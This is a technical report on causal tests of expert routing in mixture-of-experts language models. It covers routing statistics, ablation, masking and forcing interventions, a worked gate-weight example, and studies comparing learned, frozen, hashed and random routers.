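# Causal tests of expert routing in mixture-of-experts language models

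## How routing works and what it means to test it causally

Mixture-of-experts language models are neural networks in which only part of the network runs for each token (a word or piece of a word). In an ordinary transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network in most or all layers with many parallel ones, called experts. A small function called the router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores run. The model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses for each token. OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them per token (Muennighoff, Soldaini et al., *OLMoE*,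 2024).

The router's choices are easy to record, and they often look meaningful. In layer 7 of OLMoE-1B-7B, one expert is the router's first choice for 91 percent of the occurrences of "brother" and 78 percent of those of "daughter". Another is the first choice for most occurrences of "Iraq", "Lebanon" and "Egypt". The first could be called a family expert and the second a geography expert, but counts alone cannot establish that the model needs them to write about families and places. A causal test changes the routing, for instance by removing an expert or sending other tokens to it, and measures the effect on the output. The question throughout this report is when a pattern in the recorded routing predicts the result of such a change.

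### The mixture-of-experts layer

A transformer keeps one running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The usual reference for this picture is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, traced how earlier layers pass features to later ones by writing them into small subspaces of the stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and a softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns the scores into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, each component's contribution to it also adds some amount to every word's score, up to a normalisation step (Heimersheim and Nanda, *How to use and interpret activation patching*, 2024).

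Let $h$ be a token's residual stream after the attention part of a layer, and $x$ a normalised copy of it, the hidden state that the router and the experts receive. The router is usually a single matrix $W$ with one row per expert. It produces the router logits $s = Wx$, one number $s_i$ for each of the $N$ experts; some routers also add a constant to each. Top-k routing keeps the set $S$ of the $k$ experts with the highest logits. This set is the token's route in that layer. The layer then computes

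$$h' = h + \sum_{j=1}^{m} F_j(x) + \sum_{i \in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i$ is expert $i$, $g_i$ is its gate weight, and $F_1, \dots, F_m$ are shared experts, which run for every token. Many models have none, and the first sum then drops out. An expert that ranks just below the cut contributes nothing at all, however close its logit was to that of the last expert chosen.

Models differ in how they obtain the gate weights. OLMoE-1B-7B applies the softmax to the logits of all 64 experts and uses the selected values as they are:

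$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}$$

The eight weights in a route then add up to less than 1, because the unselected experts keep their share of the total. Other models renormalise, summing only over the experts in $S$ in the denominator, so the weights of a route always add up to 1. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) give this as the general form in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, and a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, enables renormalisation for a model with the architecture of Qwen3-30B-A3B. When someone edits a route by replacing one expert with another, renormalisation also changes the weight of every expert that stays. Without it, those experts keep their weights as long as the logits stay the same.

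*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) proposed shared experts, and also proposed splitting each expert into several smaller ones and running more of them. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), shared experts are meant to capture knowledge common to many contexts, so that the routed experts need not each learn it. The router does not control this part of the layer's work, so the shared experts still run in a causal test that removes every routed expert. Using many small experts also increases the number of possible routes. With 64 experts and 8 active, as in OLMoE-1B-7B, a single token has 4,426,165,368 possible routes through a single layer, so experiments test only some of them.

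### Routing statistics and the meanings read from them

A routing statistic measures the router's behavior without changing it. The simplest is how often an expert runs. Muennighoff and colleagues define several more. Domain specialization is the share of tokens from a domain, such as scientific papers, that the router sends to a given expert. If OLMoE-1B-7B routed tokens evenly, this share would be 8/64, or 12.5 percent. Vocabulary specialization is the same share for a single vocabulary item, such as "brother". Co-activation is how often one expert runs when another does.

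Muennighoff and colleagues write that an expert with 0 percent domain specialization can be removed without affecting performance in that domain. This is true because an expert that never runs for a set of tokens adds nothing to their processing. They also take high specialization as a sign that the experts hold little redundant knowledge, but routing counts alone can't establish this. An expert that runs for nearly every token of a domain may do something indispensable there, or something that other experts would do just as well.

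Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*, offer a careful example of reading meaning from routes. They took about a thousand pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry". In some pairs the word has the same sense in both sentences, and in others it has different senses (one carries camping gear; sound carries over water). For each pair they counted how many experts the two routes have in common and corrected the count for chance. Two random routes of $k$ experts out of $N$ share $k^2/N$ experts on average, so an overlap of $o$ experts gets the score

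$$\frac{o - k^2/N}{k - k^2/N}$$

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical routes. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with $k = 6$ and $N = 64$, chance overlap is about 0.56 experts, and two routes with four experts in common score 0.63. In all six models of the study, from DeepSeek-V2-Lite to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, overlap was higher when the sense was the same (p < 0.001 averaged over layers), most clearly in the middle layers. The gap is small, a few hundredths of a point on this scale. A companion experiment kept the sentence and replaced the word, with "splendid" or "notable" standing in for "glorious", and found more overlap for the closer synonym.

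So routes contain information about meaning. Olson and colleagues only observed the router, so their design cannot show whether meaning depends on routes. Routes can differ between senses because the router is a function of the hidden state $x$. By the time "carry" reaches the router of a middle layer, attention has already mixed the rest of the sentence into its vector, so the two senses have different vectors. A linear map of different vectors will tend to give different logits. Anything the hidden state encodes, such as word sense, topic, language or position in the sentence, can affect the routes in this way.

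Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, prove that tokens with similar hidden states must get similar router logits. The distance between two tokens' logits is at most the distance between their hidden states along the main directions in which the data vary, multiplied by a factor for how strongly the router responds to those directions, plus a remainder that is small when those directions hold most of the variation. Tokens with quite different hidden states can also get similar logits, both under the theorem and in the paper's measurements on five models.

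As an extreme case, suppose that all experts in a layer were exact copies of one another, with renormalised gate weights. The router could still send the two senses of "carry" to different experts, and the overlap scores could match those Olson and colleagues found, but the choice of expert would have no effect on the output. Real experts are not copies, and they arguably should differ in ways that match their tokens, since each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. A semantic reading is therefore a reasonable hypothesis, but it still needs to be tested.

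It is also hard to say what an expert's tokens have in common. *RouterInterp* (2026) predicted routes from features of the hidden state, found with a sparse autoencoder (a tool that breaks a vector into many separately active parts). The features that predicted a given expert fell into an average of 10.8 distinct clusters in one layer of OLMoE-1B-7B and 11.3 in one layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. A label like "family expert" may therefore describe only one of about eleven clusters.

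### Ways of changing the routing

*From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) places the problem on computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, whose lowest rung covers claims about association and whose next rung covers claims about intervention. Routing statistics belong to the lowest rung. Reaching the next one requires editing the model's computation, which can be done in several ways.

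Zeroing an expert replaces its output $E_i(x)$ with a vector of zeros and leaves the rest of the layer alone. Engmann and colleagues do this for one expert at one token in one layer. The experimenter must decide whether the remaining experts keep their gate weights or the missing expert's weight is redistributed among them. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero is a somewhat arbitrary replacement, since there is nothing special about an activation of zero. Using the component's average output over a dataset is slightly more principled.

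Masking an expert prevents the router from selecting it. The experimenter sets the expert's router logit to minus infinity before the top-k step, so the router selects the next-ranked expert instead. The layer still runs $k$ experts, so the amount of computation does not change, and the experiment tests whether the remaining experts can compensate for the missing one.

Forcing makes a chosen expert process a token that the router might not have sent to it. Experimenters can add a constant bias to the expert's router logit, or put the expert into the route directly with a gate weight they choose. They can force the route at a single layer or along a whole expert path, which is the sequence of routes through the layers. Some researchers force such paths after finding that the paths group tokens by meaning.

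A swap replaces the whole route with another, which may be taken from a recorded run on different text or chosen at random. Yoon and colleagues draw alternative routes with the same number of experts from the 32 highest-scoring experts for the token, recompute the gate weights, and run the rest of the model as usual. Because each route still uses $k$ experts, a change in the result cannot come from a change in the amount of computation.

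Retraining the model under another routing rule is the most drastic intervention. Tokens are routed randomly, or by a fixed function of the token, from the start or for much of training, and the experts adapt to these routes. The other interventions all act on a finished model, whose experts were trained only on the tokens its own router sent them. Swapping in a different expert may do damage more because the router and experts adapted to each other than because the original choice was better. Retraining shows how much a model loses if it never had a learned router, but not what a particular expert does in a model that has one.

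In all the tests on a trained model, the edit changes the residual stream, which every later router takes as input, so later routes may change too. An experimenter can let them change, which gives the total effect of the edit, or hold them to the routes the model takes without the edit, which isolates the part of the effect that does not pass through later routing.

### Necessity and sufficiency

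A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs with only that component active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, gives these definitions and a test for each. The test for necessity is ablation, and the test for sufficiency is to copy the component's activity from a run that has the relevant information into one that lacks it. For experts, necessity means that removing the expert impairs the behaviour, and sufficiency means that forcing the model to use the expert produces it. This sufficiency is weaker than the definition requires, because the attention layers and all the other experts are still active. If forcing a "French expert" makes the model switch to French, the expert is enough only in combination with everything else the model is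 doing.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain with two small circuits. If an output needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but removing one has no visible effect because the other remains. The second case could arise in a mixture-of-experts layer, where two experts that raise the same word's score by similar amounts can each look useless in a removal test. Components can also compensate for each other in ordinary transformers, which have no routers. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, when researchers disabled one component, others made up about 70 percent of its effect. Masking with reselection allows this kind of compensation by design, because the router replaces the masked expert with another.

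*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that if intervening on part of a model changes the output, this shows only that the part can be used to change the behaviour. Other parts may work equally well, and the model may not have needed this one. Claiming that the output on a particular input would have been different without a component also requires stating what is held fixed when the component is removed. For an expert, this includes the gate weights of the other experts on the route.

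The effect of removing experts also depends on the test text. Wang and colleagues pruned the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, keeping only the 12 of 32 experts in each layer that ran most often on a single hand-written paragraph. Pruning up to two layers this way raised the loss by less than 10 percent on prompts from four subjects, but the loss rose substantially when the test text also included the completions that follow the prompts.

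### Loss, probabilities and generated text

An experimenter can measure the effect of an intervention by the change in the model's loss. The loss at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. The average loss over a large text, often exponentiated into perplexity, is the standard summary of how well a language model predicts. It registers small effects, but because it covers all words at once, a rise in average loss does not show which ability suffered.

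Next-token probabilities can be used to test something narrower, such as whether the edit raised "Paris" relative to "Rome". Yoon and colleagues use the probability of the next token in a worked solution that they have verified as correct. Probabilities need careful interpretation because they are not proportional to the scores they are computed from. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a word's score can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer differences between scores for exploratory work, but warn that damage that pushes a model towards uniform guessing also lowers the wrong answer's score, which can look like an improvement.

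Generated text and benchmark accuracy are the measures closest to what users see, but they are also the least precise. An edit may shift every probability without changing the chosen words, or it may change one early word and, as a result, the whole answer. An expert can therefore have a measurable effect on loss but none on accuracy, so a null result in generated text is weak evidence that an expert does nothing.

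### A worked example

In this example, a layer has four experts, top-2 routing, renormalised gate weights and no shared expert. The router logits for one token are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. At a gate weight of 1, the experts' outputs would add 1, −0.5, 0.9 and −2 to the score of a target word. The router selects experts 1 and 2, with gate weights of $e^2/(e^2+e^1) = 0.73$ and $0.27$, so the layer adds $0.73 \times 1 + 0.27 \times (-0.5)$, or about 0.60, to the word's score. (Without renormalisation, the weights would be 0.61 and 0.22, and the sum 0.50.) Interventions on the layer can be compared by their effect on this sum.

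| Intervention | Experts that run, with gate weights | Added to the target word's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (native) | 1 (0.73), 2 (0.27) | 0.60 |
| Zero expert 1, keep the other weight | 2 (0.27) | −0.13 |
| Zero expert 1, renormalise | 2 (1.00) | −0.50 |
| Mask expert 1, let the router reselect | 2 (0.62), 3 (0.38) | 0.03 |
| Replace expert 1 by expert 3 at the same weight | 3 (0.73), 2 (0.27) | 0.52 |
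| Force expert 4 with a bias of 8 | 4 (0.99), 1 (0.01) | −1.98 |
| Put expert 4 in expert 2's place at the same weight | 1 (0.73), 4 (0.27) | 0.19 |

The measured effect of expert 1 depends on how it is removed. Zeroing it lowers the word's score by 0.73, which is exactly what it was contributing. Giving its gate weight to expert 2 lowers the score by 1.10, and masking it lowers the score by 0.57. Replacing it with expert 3 at the same weight lowers the score by only 0.07, since expert 3 raises the score almost as much. All four figures are correct. The first measures expert 1's own contribution, and the last measures how much more it contributes than one particular substitute. The masking figure falls between these two mainly because of the gate weights, not expert 3's output. Expert 3 enters at a weight of only 0.38, while the weight of expert 2, which lowers the score, rises from 0.27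 to 0.62.

The two rows on expert 4 differ even more. A bias of 8 lifts its logit from −1 to 7, which brings in expert 4 at almost full weight, drops expert 2, and reduces expert 1's weight to nearly zero. The score falls by 2.58, of which about 0.72 comes from the loss of expert 1. Substituting expert 4 for expert 2 at expert 2's weight of 0.27 lowers the score by only 0.40. Expert 4 does lower the target word's score, but the size of the drop under the bias is largely due to the bias itself, so a researcher who saw only that row might overestimate expert 4's effect. Forcing experiments therefore need a matched control, in which a different expert receives the same weight or the same bias.

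The measured effect also depends on the readout. Suppose this is the model's last layer and zeroing expert 1 changes only the target word's score. With the same routing and the same edit, a word with a native probability of 50 percent falls to about 32 percent and the loss rises by 0.43, while a word that starts at 99 percent falls to 98 percent and the loss rises by 0.01. If the model always writes the most probable word, its text may well change in the first case but stays the same in the second.

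Each row of the table corresponds to a different question, so two studies that both report the "importance" of an expert may have measured different things.

### Models that recur

Four open models appear repeatedly in the experiments. OLMoE-1B-7B started from random weights. The Qwen team built Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B from an existing dense model, Qwen-1.8B, with some added randomness (*Qwen1.5-MoE*, 2024). Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that starting from a dense model limits how far experts can specialize, since they all begin at the same point. The Qwen team counts four shared experts in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, while Engmann and colleagues count one, probably because the released configuration stores the four as a single block four times as wide as a routed expert. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a later and larger model from the same team, has 48 layers with 128 experts each, according to its model card. According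 to *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), the first of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's 27 layers keeps an ordinary feed-forward network, and the other 26 have a router.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | k | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 24 | 60 | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 (26 with experts) | 64 | 6 | 2 |

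## Training models with hash, frozen and random routing

A mixture-of-experts model can perform well and have routes that look meaningful even if the routes aren't why it performs well. Researchers can check this by training the same model again with routing that has no such meaning, such as a random table that assigns each token in the vocabulary to an expert. If the second model predicts text as well as the first, good performance is no evidence that a learned router groups tokens usefully. The comparison also needs a dense model (an ordinary transformer with one feed-forward network per layer) that does the same amount of computation per token. Otherwise, equal scores might only mean that neither model gains much from its experts.

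### Hash layers

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the router with a lookup table. Before training, the table assigns every item in the vocabulary to one expert, and it never changes afterwards. If $v_t$ is the vocabulary item at position $t$ and $x_t$ is its hidden state, the layer computes

$$E_{\text{hash}(v_t)}(x_t)$$

The expert still receives the hidden state, which contains context from the rest of the text, but that context doesn't affect which expert runs. "Carry" goes to the same expert whether someone is carrying camping gear or sound is carrying over water. In the simplest version, the table is random. A few tokens make up much of any text, so a random table gives some experts far more work than others. Roller and colleagues therefore also built a balanced table by assigning tokens in order of frequency, starting with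 the most frequent, each to the expert with the least text so far.

"Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models" compares hashing with the Switch Transformer, in which a learned router sends each token to one expert and an extra loss term keeps the experts evenly loaded. On Reddit discussions, with 64 experts in a single layer, the model with a balanced hash table reached a perplexity of 23.16, compared with 23.65 for the Switch model and 24.90 for a dense model with the same computation per token. With 128 experts, the gap between the hash and Switch models widened, with perplexities of 22.89 and 23.52. At 4.5 billion parameters, a hash model also stayed ahead of a BASE Layers model, in which an algorithm divides the tokens evenly among the experts, throughout training.

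Switch sometimes beat hashing. With five sparse layers of 16 experts each, the best Switch model scored 23.00 and the hash model 23.21. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, Switch led by 31.76 to 32.32 when the vocabulary had about 268,000 words. The learned routers of 2021 also needed careful tuning. Without its balancing term, the 64-expert Switch model scored 24.80, hardly better than the dense model. Roller and colleagues thought their results might mean that none of the existing methods routed particularly well, so a hash may have matched the learned routers of that period because those routers were weak, and the result may not apply to routing in general.

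Their comparison of different tables bears more directly on the meaning of routes. For a clustered table, they grouped vocabulary items with similar embeddings (the vectors a trained dense model uses to represent them) and gave each group its own expert. For a dispersed table, they spread the members of each of these groups across all the experts.

| Rule for choosing among 64 experts | Validation perplexity |
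|---|---|
| Balanced table | 23.16 |
| Dispersed table (similar tokens apart) | 23.17 |
| Random table | 23.22 |
| Clustered table (similar tokens together) | 23.90 |
| Hash of the previous token | 24.16 |
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Hash of the position in the text | 25.07 |

Assigning similar tokens to the same expert lost about 40 percent of the gain that a random table brings over the dense model, while assigning them to different experts lost none of it. Roller and colleagues suggest that experts are most useful for fine distinctions, which arise mainly between similar words, so similar words benefit from having different parameters. Uneven load may explain part of the gap, because clustering does not equalise the amount of text in each group. But the random table is also uneven, and it was only 0.06 behind the balanced one. In this experiment, grouping related words such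 as "brother" and "daughter" in one expert worked worse than grouping words at random, even though it looks like good organisation.

A fixed rule is not enough to produce a gain. With position hashing, each expert receives an arbitrary sample of all words, and the 64 experts bring no improvement. In another run, Roller and colleagues hashed the next token, the one the model had to predict, and perplexity fell to 1.97. Such a model is useless in practice because it needs the answer in advance, but the run shows that the choice of expert can itself carry information. The vocabulary had 8,008 items, so the choice among 64 experts narrowed the answer to about 125 of them.

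### Frozen and re-randomised routers

Unlike a learned router, a hash table is untrained and ignores context. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices*, separated these two differences by keeping an ordinary router and varying only its training. In one model, the router trained normally. In the second, it kept its random initial weights while the rest of the model trained. In the third, it received new random weights at every training step.

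The models follow GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer transformer, but have four experts in every layer, two of which run for each token. They have 295 million parameters in total and use 182 million per token. Fan and colleagues trained them on about 6 billion tokens, either from Wikipedia in English, German, French and Italian or from OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. They also trained dense models of three sizes.

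| Model | Multilingual Wikipedia | OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| Learned router | 9.907 | 22.632 |
| Router frozen at initialisation | 9.810 | 22.687 |
| Router re-randomised at every step | 11.752 | 26.879 |
| Dense, 124 million parameters | 11.815 | 26.195 |
| Dense, 182 million (same computation) | 10.831 | 24.387 |
| Dense, 295 million (same total size) | 10.071 | 22.700 |

The model with a frozen router did about as well as the one with a learned router, slightly better on Wikipedia and slightly worse on OpenWebText. On both datasets it clearly beat the dense model with the same computation. The experts therefore improved performance, but training the router added no measurable benefit. Re-randomising the router removed the whole benefit of the experts. On OpenWebText, the re-randomised model did worse than the smallest dense model, which runs one feed-forward network per layer instead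 of two.

Fan and colleagues had the resources for only one run per model, so their results don't show how much loss varies between runs. Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli (2026), in *Self-Routing*, trained a similar eight-expert GPT-2 model three times, and its loss had a standard deviation of about 0.004. Converted to loss, the gaps between frozen and learned routing in the table are 0.010 and 0.002, which chance could plausibly explain. The gap between re-randomised and learned routing is much larger, at 0.17 on both datasets.

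Mohamud and colleagues also repeated the main comparison. On WikiText, their learned router scored 26.7, a frozen random router 27.0, and a model that drew fresh random logits on every pass 34.6. The dense model, which did less computation than the others, scored 33.6. This replication used no load-balancing loss, so the frozen router's good result does not depend on one.

When Fan and colleagues routed whole sequences instead of single tokens, removing the balancing loss left a few experts in the early and late layers handling most of the text. Perplexity hardly changed (10.674 without the loss, 10.667 with it), although the usage counts alone would have made the model without the loss look defective. In the Switch models of Roller and colleagues, by contrast, leaving out the balancing term did serious damage, so the effect of uneven expert usage can depend on the design.

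### Routing by language

Fan and colleagues tested a meaningful grouping instead of an arbitrary one by sending each language in their Wikipedia data to different experts. This model scored 11.716 (lower is better). A learned router that also made one choice per sequence, used by every layer, scored 11.605. Letting each layer choose separately improved the score to 10.666. Fan and colleagues attribute this improvement to the larger number of possible paths. With two of four experts running, a single choice allows six paths, while separate choices in 12 layers allow more than two billion.

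How poor the result for routing by language is depends on how many experts ran for each sequence. If each language had only one expert, the comparable learned model is the one that selects one expert per sequence. That model scored 13.632, much worse than routing by language. Routing by language was still barely better than the 124-million-parameter dense model, which shares all its parameters across the four languages and scored 11.815.

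Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, found that routing by language worked better when they applied it to only some tokens. They trained small models, with one mixture-of-experts layer and 270 million parameters, on Wikipedia in eight languages that mostly use different scripts, among them Korean, Thai and Arabic. Each language had four of the 32 experts. Forcing every token to the experts of its language gave the worst result. Digits, punctuation and names occur in all the languages, and this rule needlessly sends them to different experts in each one. The team therefore trained a classifier to predict the language from a single token, forced only the tokens on which it was correct and confident, and let the router choose experts for the rest. When about half of all tokens were forced, the model outperformed those with every learned router they tested.

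Meaningful groups can therefore help if the grouping fits the tokens. In the same study, Falke and colleagues also measured purity, the extent to which each expert's tokens come from one language, and utilisation, how evenly the experts share the work. Across 98 configurations of the learned routers, a better combination of the two predicted a lower loss. However, they deliberately chose data with domains that were easy to separate, and most text is harder to divide.

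### Why consistent assignment matters

Frozen and re-randomised routers give different results because an expert learns from the tokens it receives. With a frozen router, each expert keeps receiving the same kinds of token and can devote its parameters to them, so a layer with many experts can store more than a layer with one. If the router keeps being re-randomised, every expert has to handle all kinds of token, and the experts learn roughly the same function, each from a fraction of the data.

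Suppose a layer has two experts, each able to learn two of four equally common words. If each expert is always sent the same two words, the layer can handle all four, and the three possible ways of pairing the words work equally well. If each word is instead sent to a random expert every time, it reaches one that has learned it only half the time on average, no matter which words the experts have learned. The layer then has no more useful capacity than a single expert. In this toy case, performance depends on whether each word always goes to the same expert, not on which words are paired.

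Fan and colleagues' re-randomised model still routes tokens by their hidden state at every step. Similar tokens therefore tend to go to the same expert within a step, but they go to a different one in the next. This suggests that grouping similar tokens helps little if the groups do not persist. Position hashing fails even though its assignment never changes. A token's position has little bearing on the next word, so every expert still has to process every kind of token.

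### What a frozen router still does

A frozen router is untrained, but its routing still depends on content, so learned and frozen routers are not equally arbitrary. Wang and colleagues proved that any linear router must give similar logits to tokens with similar hidden states. The proof does not require training, so the bound also holds for a random matrix.

The case of two experts, one of which runs, can be worked out exactly. Let the rows of the frozen router be random vectors $w_1$ and $w_2$, drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution with no preferred direction. Expert 1 runs when $(w_1 - w_2)\cdot x > 0$, so the router divides the space of hidden states with a plane through the origin in a random direction. Two hidden states at an angle $\theta$ fall on different sides with probability

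$$\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

A frozen linear router works like a hash function that tends to give similar inputs the same value. Two hidden states with a cosine similarity of 0.95, which are about 18 degrees apart, have a 10 percent chance of going to different experts, compared with 50 percent for two perpendicular states.

By the geometric argument, even an untrained router should show some of the overlap between same-sense routes that Olson and colleagues found in trained models, which affects how to interpret routing statistics from trained models.

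The rest of the model can also adjust to a frozen router. Fan and colleagues point out that the embeddings can learn to place tokens where the fixed router will separate them usefully. Mohamud and colleagues remove the router matrix entirely. Their model has $N$ experts and uses the last $N$ numbers of the hidden state as the router logits. It learns to put suitable values there, and its average loss across three runs was 2.712, against 2.711 with a learned router. Its experts also receive recognisable groups of tokens, such as punctuation, numbers and function words. Such groups can therefore form without a dedicated router, through the training of the earlier layers.

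Learned routers acquire some properties that a random matrix lacks. Wang and colleagues found that these routers align with the directions in which the hidden states vary, and that their top choices become less confident when the input text is shuffled or reversed. Wang and colleagues also analyse the effect of a load-balancing loss. Each hidden state can be written as $x_i = \mu + \xi_i$, where $\mu$ is common to all tokens and $\xi_i$ is specific to one. The router logits are then $W\mu + W\xi_i$. Because $W\mu$ is the same for every token, it pushes all tokens towards the same experts unless its entries are equal. Balancing the load therefore requires these entries to be nearly equal, since adding the same number to every logit changes neither the softmax nor the top-k selection.

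A trained router can learn to ignore the common direction in this way. In gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with a balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike in deeper layers, but their router logits do not from layer 11 onwards. Trinity-Mini-Base, trained without the loss, shows no sign of this suppression. A frozen router cannot make this adjustment, so its loads could become badly uneven if the earlier layers did not compensate. The loads did not become badly uneven in Mohamud and colleagues' GPT-2 models, which were trained without a balancing loss. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even use of the experts, the frozen router scored 0.648 and the learned one 0.617.

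### Equifinality

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, make the broadest claim of this kind, that the routing pattern does not determine how well a language model performs. (Equifinality means reaching the same end by different paths.) Their models have between 76 and 85 million parameters and eight layers with 1,024 experts each. Each expert is tiny, with a single hidden neuron, and 12 run per token. The main router, also unusual, maps the hidden state into a 64-dimensional space where every expert has a learned position, and selects the experts whose directions are closest to the token's.

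The five main variants all learn this kind of router. "Wide" selects 12 experts at once. "Deep" selects four, adds their output to the token's state, and repeats this twice, making a new selection each time. Of the other three, one varies the number of repetitions by layer, one gives each repetition its own projection, and one adds a learned multiplier to the output of the Wide version. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained each variant three times on WikiText-103, and all 15 runs ended with a perplexity between 33.93 and 34.72.

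Ternovtsii and Bilak used two one-sided tests to check whether such models are equivalent, because an ordinary significance test can fail to find a difference simply because the experiment is noisy. The researcher sets a margin $\delta$ within which a difference counts as negligible, then tests the hypothesis that the true difference is at least $\delta$ in one direction and the hypothesis that it is at least $\delta$ in the other. The two models count as equivalent only if the researcher can reject both, which requires the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference to lie between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. With a margin of 0.03 in loss, or about 1 point of perplexity, all ten pairs of variants passed.

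The conclusion depends heavily on that margin. With a margin of 0.02, only five of the ten pairs count as equivalent. Six pairs have statistically significant differences, and the interval for the most distant pair, Wide and Deep, runs from −0.030 to −0.017, which reaches the limit. The intervals come from resampling 50 batches of test text, so they measure uncertainty about the text but not variation between training runs. Training each variant three times only partly accounts for this variation. The five variants can fairly be described as equivalent within 1 point, but they all have learned routers, so this does not show that learning the routing is unnecessary.

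Ternovtsii and Bilak addressed that question by training one model with frozen random expert positions and another that routes each token by a hash of its position in the text. For comparison, they also trained a model with a standard linear router and a dense model with the same computation per token.

| Model | Perplexity | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard linear router, learned | 32.76 | 1 |
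| Wide, learned | 33.93 (mean 34.22) | 3 |
| Dense, same computation | 34.49 | 1 |
| Deep, learned | 34.62 (mean 34.65) | 3 |
| Frozen random positions | 35.03 | 1 |
| Hash of the position in the text | 36.04 | 1 |

The dense model beats both models with unlearned routers, by 0.54 and 1.55 points. People use mixture-of-experts models because they outperform dense models at the same compute per token, but without a trained router, the 1,024 experts per layer give these models no such advantage. The paper describes the step from learned to unlearned routing as "graceful degradation" because the unlearned models are only 1.1 and 2.1 points behind the best learned one, the Wide model. That description is too generous, since the Wide model leads the dense one by only 0.56 points, and losing 1.1 points turns that small gain into a small loss.

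The gap in loss between the frozen router and the best Wide run, which is the measured effect of learning to route, is 0.032. The equivalence margin, within which a difference counts as negligible, is almost as large. Measured from the average Wide run, the gap is 0.023, which is within the margin.

The dense, linear, frozen and hash results each come from a single run, so a difference of half a point is weak evidence. Two of the five learned variants, including Deep, also did slightly worse on average than the dense model. The linear router leads partly because it has 5.3 times as many routing parameters. When Ternovtsii and Bilak enlarged the Wide model's router to match, the model's perplexity fell to 33.14, closing two thirds of the gap. All the models are small and were trained for about 14 passes over the same articles.

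The poor result for hashing agrees with that of Roller and colleagues, who also found that hashing positions was no better than a dense model. It is not evidence against hashing words. The frozen result is harder to reconcile with those of Fan and of Mohamud and colleagues, whose frozen routers matched learned ones and easily beat dense models. Expert size may explain the difference. In the other two studies, each expert is a complete feed-forward network that can usefully process almost any token. With single-neuron experts, the router has to build a network from 12 neurons for each token, and a bad selection may be harder to compensate for. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying expert size under a frozen router.

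### Experts adapt to the routing they are trained with

Ternovtsii and Bilak also changed the routing of a model after training. They made the Deep model, which chooses experts three times in each layer, use its first choice all three times. Its perplexity rose from 34.62 to 37.26, which is worse than that of any model in the table above, including the one that hashes positions. Yet the Wide model, which was trained to choose only once per layer, reaches 33.93.

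The damage is surprising because the trained model selects nearly the same experts at each repetition. The sets selected at successive repetitions have an average similarity of 0.97 (the number of experts in common divided by the number in either set). The trained model evidently depends on the few changes between repetitions, whereas a model trained without them does not, because its experts have learned to do the work in another way.

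Retraining a model with different routing therefore tests something different from changing the routes in a trained model. If a model trained with a frozen router performs well, that shows a model can work without learned routing when its experts are trained with the alternative. Changing the routes after training may still badly degrade a model's performance.

Ternovtsii and Bilak compared two runs of the same design that started from different random weights, and found that the experts' output weights were no more similar than chance would produce. The words that the experts promote did overlap, with an average similarity of 0.13 to 0.15 for the best-matching pairs, against about 0.0003 for random pairs. Some of the same roles therefore appear in each run, but different experts fill them. Individual experts can still matter even though different routing schemes give similar perplexity.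 In a companion paper, Ternovtsii and Bilak report that single experts have specific effects on the output.

*Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) describes the same kind of adaptation in attention, where a small function called the gate scores earlier tokens and determines how much each one counts. In a 31-million-parameter model trained together with its gates, perplexity averaged 48.73 with learned gates and 49.83 with frozen random ones, over three runs each. When Aquino-Michaels instead froze an already trained dense model and trained only the gates, perplexity was 37.29 with learned gates and 46.86 with random ones. Learning the gates thus lowered perplexity by over 9 points when the model could not adapt, but by only about 1 point when it could. Aquino-Michaels calls this routing absorption and suggests it happens because the model has about 80 times as many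 parameters as the gates.

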